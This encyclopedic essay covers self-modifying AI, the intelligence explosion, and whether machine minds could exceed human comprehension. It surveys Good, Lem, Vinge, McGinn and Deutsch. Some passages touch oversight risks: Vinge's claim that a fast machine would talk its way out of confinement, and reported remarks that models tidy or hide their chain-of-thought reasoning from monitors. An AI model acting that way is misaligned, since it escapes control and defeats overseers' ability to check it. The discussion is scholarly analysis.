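# Self-editing machine intelligence and the limits of human comprehension

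## The argument and where it came from

Self-editing machine intelligence is artificial intelligence that changes its own program code, learned parameters or training process, or those of its direct successor. Since the late 1950s mathematicians and novelists, and lately the people who build such systems, have argued that it carries a risk unlike that of other machines. They argue that evolution shaped brains slowly and under tight constraints, and that nobody can open a brain, read how it works and rewrite it, whereas all of this is possible with a mind made of software. If the machine itself does the rewriting, and does it quickly, it could soon think in ways that people can neither name nor judge. People would then have to live with a very capable mind that they could not assess.

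Five premises carry the argument:

1. A mind made of software is open to inspection, copying and rewriting in ways that a brain is not.
2. Evolution explored only a small and constrained part of the space of possible minds, meaning the set of all ways to build a thinking system.
3. Self-editing can be fast.
4. The products of self-editing can think in ways that humans cannot label or evaluate.
5. A mind of that kind would be dangerous.

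Any one of these claims can be false while the other four are true. Software might be easy to copy but so complicated that a machine with full access to its own parts could not find a useful change to make. Perhaps evolution produced few kinds of mind because only a few kinds work, in which case an engineered mind would think much as people do. Self-improvement might be real but slow, if each gain requires more experiments than the last. A machine might become far more capable than its makers and still be understandable to anyone willing to spend years studying it. And a mind might be harmless or very harmful whether or not anyone understands it.

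The premises also differ in strength. The first four concern what can happen, or what evolution left untried, while the fifth concerns what would happen. Someone who grants the first four has granted only a possibility, and still needs an account of how likely it is and what such a mind would do. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point that evidence for one step of such an argument does not automatically support the whole pathway. They also argue that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine, so the fifth premise need not assume a hostile machine.

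### What there is to edit

Most of the systems now under discussion are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes text in numerical form and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them without anyone setting them by hand. A computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and nudges the weight that way. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times.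 In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the network attempts tasks and the adjustments favour whatever earned a reward.

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model. It gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that can pursue a task over many steps. An agent that edits itself may rewrite its scaffold, which is readable code like any other. It may also alter the model's weights or change the training process that will produce its successor.

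Self-editing becomes recursive self-improvement only when each improvement also makes the system better at producing further ones. An agent that rewrites its scaffold to use less memory has edited itself, but this isn't recursive self-improvement unless the saved memory helps it find the next rewrite. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that takes a system far beyond human ability in a short time.

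### From Good to Vinge

The phrase "intelligence explosion" and the third premise both come from the British statistician I. J. Good, who arrived at them in stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. (Perceptrons were early neural networks.) He left the fifth premise open, writing that the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

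Three years later, Good (1962) set out a fuller plan in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good recognized that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The essay therefore already includes both kinds of self-editing, in which a machine changes itself or designs its successor. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. In another, he proposed that a machine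 makes a "judgement" when it reaches a decision whose logic its designers do not fully understand, and predicted that reinforcement would produce such decisions.

Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The deduction is sound as far as the first better machine, but it doesn't establish how much better that machine would be or how long the design would take. Without some claim about both, it supports a sequence of improvements but not an explosion.

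The 1965 paper is less gloomy about the other premises than its reputation suggests. Good opened it by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which comes close to reversing the fifth premise. He expected the first one to rest on vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that people would probably build it in their own image. Machines would make the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is the closest he came to the fourth premise. He also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

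By then the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had argued that people could lose control of a machine without any explosion. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, discussed a draughts program that adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. He conceded that people may in principle be able to comprehend any machine they make, sooner or later, but denied that they would do so in time. Criticism of a machine is useless if people understand it only after it has finished its task, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. This is a weaker form of the fourth premise, since it requires only that the machine be fast, not that it use strange concepts, and Wiener drew the fifth premise directly from it.

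The clearest early statement of the second premise is in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a treatise on the future of technology by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Lem imagined an engineer who wants to build a machine more intelligent than himself. If the engineer writes the machine's program, the program limits its intelligence, so Lem proposed that he not write one. The engineer could instead treat the machine as a "black box" whose inputs and outputs serve his purpose, while nobody, including him, knows what happens in between. As evidence that this can work, Lem noted that a person can jump a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics of the jump. He recommended trying every avenue in the search for such devices, especially those that had remained closed to evolution. He suspected that humans are "rather ordinary" among intelligent beings, because selection had formed them on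 a small number of parameters, and that engineers could reach nature's results by other routes. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits him on this basis with anticipating deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Lem also argued for the fourth premise. He rejected the comforting view that people could follow a clever machine as pupils follow a teacher, understanding a geometry they could never have invented. Suppose a machine produces a theory of human society as a system of equations in a great many variables. The reader must first learn the theory's language and then hold its parts in mind, but they are too large for human memory. The machine can simplify the theory, but each simpler version loses something and may still be too hard. Lem compared the reader to a king whose sage cuts a library down from a caravan of camels to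 one mule's load, and then to a few books a slave can carry, but even these are too complicated. The argument depends mostly on the size of the theory.

Lem then described a danger that involves no malice. People who supervise machines that run an economy would need other machines to check the results. If two machines gave conflicting results, the supervisor could do no better than toss a coin, so he "is not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is". Lem dismissed the idea of a machine revolt as an old satanic myth. In his story *Golem XIV* (1973), which Brown summarises, the fourth premise holds but the usual form of the fifth fails. The military builds a superintelligent computer, which rejects the values its makers tried to instil and shares almost no human motives. It also has no interest in power, so humanity is in no danger of a takeover.

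In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) linked the speed of machine thought to the limits of human understanding by comparing three rates of problem-solving. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because they can only try things out in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge called this point the Singularity and wrote that beyond it "our models must be discarded". He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind, and asked whether a sped-up dog's mind would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He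 added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. This is a simple case of the first premise, and Vinge returned to the idea when he listed the ability to copy and merge pieces of a self among the essential features of strong superhumanity.

Vinge was more pessimistic about the danger than Good and Lem. He thought human extinction was possible and doubted that confinement would work, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. Yet he also reported the idea that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon", which uses the second premise to argue against the fifth.

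Unpredictability and explosive growth are separate claims, though writers after Vinge often treated them as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguished them. He attributed to Vinge the claim that minds smarter than humans make the future strange or, in its strong form, absolutely unpredictable. He attributed to Good and himself the claim that intelligence feeds back into its own improvement and, in its strong form, that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. He argued that the moderate versions of the two claims support each other, but the strong versions tend to contradict each other. The five premises could conflict in a similar way. If nobody could know anything about how a self-edited mind would act, nobody could know that it would be dangerous, so the fifth premise can have support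 only if the fourth claims less than total ignorance.

None of these writers predicted dates reliably. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. Lem later admitted that he was wrong to expect artificial intelligence soon. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

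### The argument in 2026

The current form of the argument comes from inside the industry. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" (Pachocki, 2026): it is mostly the product of one straightforward optimisation step, repeated many times with a vast amount of computing power. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside the resulting network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs are in effect experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable.

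This is an engineering account of Lem's black box, and it is a problem for the first premise. Good imagined a machine that would learn its own construction and then improve on it, but a grown network has no blueprint to learn. Anyone with access can copy its weights exactly or change any one of them, which nobody can do with a brain, but reading the weights is not enough to know which ones to change.

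Pachocki also reports that it is getting harder to tell how capable the systems are. Current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure, so the systems' mix of abilities differs from a person's. A system can be very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything. He adds that because the machine's intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would.

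OpenAI has checked its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which encourages models to tidy up what they write. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He does not think these problems are necessarily insurmountable.

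On the third premise, Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that on the current path the systems of the next few years will increasingly drive their own development. He bases this on internal results that outsiders cannot inspect. His position gives him an unusually good view of the evidence, but also a stake in how powerful the technology appears. However, he also asks in his essay for slower development and mandatory safety rules.

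Citing a companion post, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. That figure measures effort and is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When agents worked for four to eight hours on a task and succeeded, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over. OpenAI nonetheless aims to have an automated researcher that can set its own questions with less human input by March 2028, and acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

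## What it means for a mind to exceed human comprehension

According to the fourth premise, self-editing could produce a mind whose thinking humans cannot label or evaluate. The writers who first made the argument described different problems. Wiener's machine was too fast for people to understand in time, Lem's theory was too large for human memory, and Vinge's sped-up dog might never reach a human insight. More time would solve Wiener's problem and a good summary might solve Lem's, but neither would help the dog reach a human insight.

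The phrase "beyond comprehension" covers at least five conditions, each with its own test:

1. *Unpredictable*: nobody can tell what the mind will do next. To test this, people write down its next move in advance and see whether they do better than a simple guess.
2. *Unsurveyable*: its reasoning is too long for a person to read through and check as a whole. The test is to give one competent person the full record and plenty of time.
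3. *Unexplained*: people can check its result but cannot say why it holds. The test is to change the problem slightly and ask them, before they check, whether the result survives.
4. *Unlabelled*: it reasons with concepts that humans do not have. The test is whether people can use the words they already know to sort new cases as the mind sorts them.
5. *Closed*: humans could never acquire those concepts. The test would be to try every possible way of teaching them, and to fail each time.

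### Conditions that time can cure

Unpredictability is the weakest condition, since things with no mind can meet it. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when a fairly small number of very simple trading programs took 1,000 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. The index recovered just as fast, and Wolpert writes that there is still no formal understanding of what happened. The programs had no minds, and the crash came from how they interacted.

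A mind can also fail to predict something it fully understands. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that even a perfect, god-like mind could not predict a process with random causes. A weak chess player who cannot guess a champion's next move can often follow the champion's explanation of it afterwards.

Whether people can follow a piece of reasoning depends on their tools and colleagues. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish what an unaided brain can do from what brains can do with writing, mathematics, computers and one another. No scientist could model the climate in her head, but scientists can model it with computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues hold that the scientific community does. That claim is reasonable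 for an experiment whose parts different teams can check separately, but it is less reassuring when someone has to judge a mind as a whole. If a thousand people each read a thousandth of its reasoning, perhaps none of them will notice a fault in how the parts combine.

Even one line of arithmetic can be easy to check and hard to explain. The number 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone with a pencil and an hour can confirm this, but the multiplication doesn't show why the number has these two factors. Proofs found with the help of machines also raise the question of why a result holds, even when it can be checked.

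Quantum mechanics, a much larger case, gives extremely accurate predictions, yet physicists struggle to make sense of it. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that "understanding" covers two relations, one between a theory and the world and the other between a theory and a mind. Either can hold without the other. Astronomers once understood Ptolemy's earth-centred system well, although it was false. Quantum mechanics may be a true theory that nobody will ever find intuitive.

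Being unable to picture something is a different and lesser failure than being unable to understand it. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, which mathematicians can describe exactly but probably cannot visualise. They can still explain that it has sixteen corners because each new dimension doubles the number, from two for a line to four for a square and eight for a cube.

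These gaps in understanding need not be permanent. Investigators can reconstruct a crash from its records, mathematicians can find a shorter route to a result, and a later theory can show that an isolated fact belongs to a pattern. But a self-editing system may have changed by the time anyone understands it. People would have to keep a copy of each version they meant to study. Software allows that, but they would then understand an old version while a newer one was running.

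A missing concept can be temporary too. A child of five cannot follow relativity theory but may master it at twenty. Whole communities can also grow comfortable with an idea that once baffled them, though not always because they understand it. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, recalls that Newton thought it absurd for one body to act on another across empty space without contact. Later physicists used the idea without discomfort. In Chomsky's reading, they had lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible, and still lacked the understanding Newton had wanted. People might come to accept a machine's concepts in the same way, by learning to calculate with them. Whether trained networks contain concepts that humans lack is an empirical question.

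Closure is different because it is permanent, which also makes it hard to test. Chomsky's example is a rat in a prime-number maze. As the blog post *Cognitive Capacity* explains, the rat must turn the same way at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Rats can learn very complicated mazes for a reward, but they never learn this one, however long they train. People can diagnose the rat's failure because they have the concept of a prime number. Nobody can diagnose human failures in the same way, so when humans fail to understand something, they can observe only that they have failed so far.

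Wolpert suggests that people could one day ask more capable successors, biological or artificial, whether there are things humans can never grasp. But if a machine said there were, people would have no direct way to check. At best, they could watch it succeed repeatedly at a task that they could not learn to do, however much they were taught.

### The case for closure

The definition comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, which calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. The general argument that humans are closed to something has three premises.

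Fodor (1983) gave the name "epistemic boundedness" to the thesis that built-in constraints limit the problems human beings can solve, and so the things they can know. According to Boudry and colleagues, he thought that any finite cognitive system has an internal structure that limits what it can represent, whether or not it evolved, and he dismissed the idea of an unbounded one as incoherent. If he was right, a self-edited mind would also have blind spots, and it would exceed human comprehension only where its limits differed from human ones.

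Another premise is that human minds, like other minds, have limits. Chomsky argues by analogy with the body. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives the mind its scope also sets its limits. He has long distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. What counts as a mystery depends on the organism. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot. Chomsky considers all this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

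Chomsky's argument establishes only that human comprehension has limits, not where they lie. His own examples also suggest that a limit on what humans can do unaided need not limit what they can find out. He notes that people can sometimes duplicate the feats of ants and bees with instruments, and people who cannot grow wings have built aeroplanes.

The remaining premise is that something can be real, and have an ordinary explanation, even if a given mind cannot represent it. Electrons exist, although monkeys presumably cannot conceive of them. McGinn also imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, but it might still notice that the things it saw needed explaining, and it would then be permanently puzzled. Closure can therefore leave a mind able to ask a question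 that it can never answer.

Together these premises imply that humans may be closed to some true theories. McGinn goes further and argues that the theory of how brains produce consciousness is one of them. He holds that some natural property of the brain must explain the link, and considers how people might form a concept of that property. Introspection acquaints them with conscious states but doesn't show how those states depend on the brain. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain consciousness. The remaining route is inference from what people perceive, as when they arrived at the idea of molecules by imagining smaller versions of familiar objects. But this kind of inference introduces only what is needed to explain the physical evidence, and McGinn argues that consciousness never appears in that evidence, so he concludes that people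 can't form the concept this way either.

McGinn writes in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not help solve the problem. However big their brains became, human descendants would remain stumped as long as they drew their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that formed all its concepts the way people form mathematical ones might solve the problem easily. If McGinn is right, a machine could never cross such a boundary through speed and memory alone. It might cross it by rewriting its own way of forming concepts, which self-editing makes at least conceivable.

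The particular claim about consciousness is much weaker than the general case. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn wants to show that people cannot reach the true theory, but his arguments concern how baffled they feel. People can have a true theory and still be baffled by it, as quantum mechanics shows. The objection is strong, though it doesn't fully address McGinn's argument about inference, which concerns where concepts come from and would stand even if nobody felt baffled. A natural solution could exist that humans cannot find, but Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn’s Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking humans cannot find one are incompatible with there being one.

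One of Wolpert's arguments about how much might be beyond human comprehension is statistical. It considers whether each species has all the abilities needed to understand physical reality in full. Every species that people can assess fails this test, since human science contains things that none of them could understand. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n cases with the same result, the probability that the next case will match is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With n in the billions, the rule makes it almost certain that humans fail too. Wolpert admits that this is crude. The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the others, but humans are the one species with an obvious claim to be different, since only they have a science by which to assess the others.

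His more original argument concerns the form of human thought. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Either reality happens to fit the form people use to talk to one another, or people can conceive only of the part that fits. An ant that could state the laws of nature only as scent trails might be as impressed by how well scent trails described its world as people are by mathematics.

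Wolpert asks whether humans lack something as basic as the ability to conceive of a question, which a paramecium, a single-celled organism, does not have. Such a limit would differ from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can conceive of the number. Wolpert concedes that nobody can settle whether humans have such a limit with present methods of reasoning, and that his own essay is a finite string of symbols.

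The argument does little to distinguish people from present-day machines, because a digital computer also works on finite strings of symbols, and so would a program that rewrote itself on one. Wolpert still expects artificial successors to conceive of more than people can. His example is a network of AIs that make contracts with one another in the form of programs. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, because they can express any computation. But this is a limit on prediction, and it applies to computers as much as to people.

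### The universality reply

The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. In passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If the claim is instead that some other intelligence could understand something humans could not, however much automation they had, he says it amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

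The first half of the dilemma rests on a basic result of computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine, given the right instructions and enough tape, can do the work of any other. A person with a pencil, enough paper and the same rules can do it too, so a person could in principle carry out every step of any program, however strange.

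In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) defends a stronger claim, about learning rather than computing. He asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learner can keep improving itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. He finds serious arguments against this. Every animal has a limit to what it can learn, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. For half a century, programs designed to improve themselves had eventually stopped improving. Any learner that works well is also biased towards certain kinds of pattern, which makes it less general.

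On the other side, Hall reports that many people feel no fixed limit to what they could learn, given time, as if they were "slow Turing machines with short tapes". He finds science the most convincing example. Individuals get stuck in their assumptions, but a community of researchers can try many, and seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. He concludes that the scientific community is a universal learner even if the average person falls just short. Machines may become faster and store more information, but in his view they will differ from people in quantity, not in kind.

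Quantity can matter a great deal. By Hall's own estimate, a human-level mind running a thousand times faster would produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. The inference from science to universality also has a gap, because a process can go on forever and still leave things out, just as counting 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on never reaches 7.

The other half of Deutsch's dilemma also has a gap. McGinn thinks that the theory of consciousness is natural and that some differently built mind might find it. Anything that some mind can explain is explicable, so Deutsch can call it supernatural only by assuming that humans can explain whatever any mind can, which is the point in dispute. Participants in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* add that people cannot list the ideas they are unable to have, so they have no strong evidence that there are none. Another objection there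 is that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory and that nobody can wipe and reload a brain. One defender answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it, but this does not address the point about reloading a brain.

Boudry and colleagues are more cautiously optimistic. They doubt that inquiry will ever stop completely, and think it more likely that researchers would need more and more resources for smaller and smaller gains. Since people can combine mind-extending tools in endless ways, anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no combination could help. That is a fair demand in a philosophical debate, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a machine is safe, because people who intend to rely on understanding the machine need to understand it already.

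### Carrying out the steps

A computation that a person could reproduce by hand in principle can be far too long to reproduce in practice. Suppose a machine performs 10^15 operations a second, a modest rate for present AI hardware. A person who did one operation a second, without sleep, would need 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years, to reproduce one second of its work. If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about 35 hours, but in real computations many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

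Deutsch would answer that people can use a computer, which works very well for prediction. Anyone who has an exact copy of a program and its inputs can run the copy first and see what the original will do. People may therefore be able to predict a software mind by experiment even if nobody could predict it by thinking about it, as long as they can reproduce its circumstances, including any random numbers it uses. But running the copy doesn't help them understand the mind, because the second run is as long as the first and leaves the same result unexplained and the same concepts unlabelled.

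A person might do a whole calculation by hand and still not understand the result. One participant in the same discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, which a few short rules define and which grows so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. The participant says they could compute A(5, 5) with unlimited time and paper and still not understand the answer. On this account, understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world, forming opinions about it and being able to transform it in appropriate ways. That may not require the calculation, since a mathematician can see from the rules why the values grow so fast without working out A(5, 5).

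Another participant imagines going back to teach a kindergarten child the physics of semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols and perform each operation, but he would have no idea why he was performing any of them, and if he forgot one he could not work it out again. This suggests a practical way to test whether someone understands a procedure, which is to remove a step and see if they can work out what is missing.

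The universality of computation shows that humans can in principle carry out any computation, but it does not settle whether they can understand every concept. Deutsch separately conjectures that people are universal explainers, which nobody has proved or refuted. The argument about risk does not depend on the answer. If people had a month to decide whether to trust a machine whose concepts took twenty years to learn, they would be no better placed to decide than if they could never learn those concepts.

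### Incomprehensible but not intelligent

Incomprehensible thought is not necessarily superior thought. In a public question-and-answer session, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described what would happen if someone scrambled the weights of a neural network that makes pictures of familiar things. In his view, the network's computation would be just as sophisticated as before, but it would no longer resemble anything people do in their heads, and people would find it incomprehensible.

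The claim about sophistication depends on Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, which holds that a vast range of natural and artificial systems, including the weather and brains, carry out computations of equivalent sophistication. The principle is a broad hypothesis, not a theorem, but the example works without it. Scrambling only rearranges the network's numbers, so the network does exactly as many multiplications and additions as before. The scrambled network would be useless to people, and they could not predict its output without running it, read through its workings or describe its internal patterns.

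People have mistaken natural processes for minds before. Wolfram recalls that Guglielmo Marconi picked up eerie, unidentified radio sounds while crossing the Atlantic in a yacht, and that Nikola Tesla theorized they were messages from Martians. The sounds came from the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere.

The fourth premise therefore has to combine strangeness with ability. The evidence of ability has to come from results that people can check without understanding how the machine reached them, such as the two factors of 2^67 − 1 or a won game of chess. A scrambled network would fail every such check. If a system passes many of them and people still cannot follow its reasoning, they have good evidence that there is something to understand.

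Wolfram also suggests a way to think about how strange a mind is. He treats minds as points in a space of possible rule systems, and defines the distance between two of them as the computation needed to translate the thinking of one into that of the other. He guesses that minds lie much further apart in this space than stars do in physical space. Nobody has measured such a distance, but in this picture the difficulty of understanding another mind can increase by degrees, whereas "closure" suggests a fixed limit. A self-editing system that began close to human thought because it was trained on human writing could move a little further away with each edit, and each move could increase the computation needed for translation.

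## Why evolved brains may be a poor guide to what minds can be

A self-editing system can drift far from human thought only if very different kinds of mind are possible. Until computers arrived, people had met only minds produced by natural selection, so they have little direct evidence about any other kind. The case for very different minds therefore rests on an argument about natural selection, which works under constraints that leave many designs untried. A designer free of those constraints might reach some of those designs.

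Writers often conclude from this both that minds could be more capable than human minds, with faster thought or larger memories, and that they could be different, with concepts that people lack. Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity differ in much the same way. Only the second conclusion supports the claim about unlabelled concepts, but much of the familiar evidence concerns capability.

### What natural selection can build

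Natural selection has no foresight. In *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum (2021) describes lions eating baby gazelles generation after generation, until one happens to have longer legs and escapes. Its descendants inherit the longer legs, and the trait spreads because gazelles that have it leave more young.

A beneficial trait can spread very slowly. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of e^s each generation, where s is the fitness advantage. A trait that starts in one individual in 10,000 then takes ln(9,999)/s generations to reach half the population. For an advantage of 0.1 per cent, that is about 9,200 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, convert this to 230,000 years for humans. Even with an advantage of 10 per cent, it takes 92 generations.

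Evolution also has to start from parts that already exist. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, François Jacob (1977) compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of string, wood and old cardboard without knowing exactly what it will be. He rejected the more common comparison to an engineer, who works from a plan with materials made for the job. One of his examples is the lung. Some fish in stagnant water began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface there was an advantage, so pouches formed and, over many generations, grew into lungs.

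Genes change in a similar way. A copying error leaves an organism with a spare copy of a gene, which can then change freely while the original keeps working. Jacob put the chance of a working protein arising from scratch at practically zero. He overstated the point, because biologists have since found genes that arose from non-coding DNA, but most new genes are altered old ones.

Every stage in the evolution of a new trait must also leave the organism able to survive and reproduce. Bostrom and Sandberg use this constraint to explain why humans still have an appendix. Appendicitis can kill without surgery and tends to strike the young, so people would probably have been fitter with no appendix at all. But a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so each small step towards losing the organ lowers fitness. Biologists call this a local optimum, meaning that every small change lowers fitness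 although some large change would raise it. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix in an hour, without anyone having to live with the intermediate stages.

Selection also favours intelligence only so far as it helps organisms reproduce. Human ancestors left more descendants by finding food, mates and allies than by proving theorems. Jacob wrote that the brain evolved in the service of the gonads. He thought that evolution had laid a new cortex over older emotional centres, and compared the result to an old horse cart with a jet engine. Comparative neuroscientists no longer think that mammals added a cortex on top of a reptile's brain, because reptiles and birds have counterparts of it. The point about reproduction doesn't depend on Jacob's anatomy.

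Kershenbaum asks what would change if living things could plan their own evolution. Robot gazelles would know that longer legs are better and would redesign themselves, while robot lions would rewrite their own software to stalk more quietly. A parent machine could design one offspring to swim and another to fly, without evolutionary leftovers such as wisdom teeth. He argues that resources would still run out, a design that suits one purpose would be worse for another, and clever rivals would exploit any strategy that leaves an opening. A single self-editing system in a data centre might have few rivals at first, but it would face limited resources and design trade-offs.

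Foresight is also a matter of degree. An engineer who knows that longer legs help must still find out which change lengthens them. Nobody has a blueprint of a trained neural network, so a system that edits its own weights may have to make a change and test the result, much as happens in natural selection. Its one clear advantage over natural selection is that a bad version need not be fatal. The system can return to a saved copy, or deliberately work through several worse versions to reach a better one, so it is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

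### The brain beside the computer

Brains also have physical limits that computers do not share. The approximate figures below are standard ones from physiology and engineering.

| | Human brain | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | At most a few hundred impulses a second for most neurons | One to several billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres, about 1 in the slowest | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
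| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for one AI chip, and hundreds of megawatts for a very large data centre |
| Size | A newborn's head, about 35 centimetres around, must fit through the birth canal | No comparable limit |

Computer chips can signal roughly ten million times as often as neurons, and their signals travel roughly two million times as fast. This doesn't mean that a computer thinks millions of times faster, because a brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. Each neuron also combines thousands of inputs, which takes a chip many operations to imitate.

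Energy tightly constrains the brain. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. In newborns it accounts for 60 per cent of metabolism, which puts mother and child in competition for food. The birth canal also limits brain size, because walking upright requires a narrow pelvis. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014) point out in *What is superintelligence?* that data centres have no such constraint.

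The brain is slow partly because it saves energy. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* gives the example of the squid's giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre. One impulse in it uses orders of magnitude more energy than an impulse in a typical neuron of the mammalian cortex, and the extra energy makes it faster. Faster nerves were therefore possible, but in most places the extra speed did not justify the energy they would have used.

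These figures are good evidence that something could outperform a brain, but poor evidence that it would think differently. By McGinn's argument, a larger brain that formed its concepts in the same way would have the same blind spots.

### Why an evolved trait may be improvable

Natural selection has worked on brains for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone who hopes to improve on them needs to explain why evolution hasn't already done so. Bostrom and Sandberg pose this challenge to proposals for enhancing human beings, and they accept three kinds of answer.

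The human brain evolved as a compromise that suited hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food, but conditions may have changed. Where food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, a larger or more active brain would have much smaller drawbacks.

People may also want something that selection never favoured. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. More mathematical ability might likewise be good for a person even if it led to fewer children.

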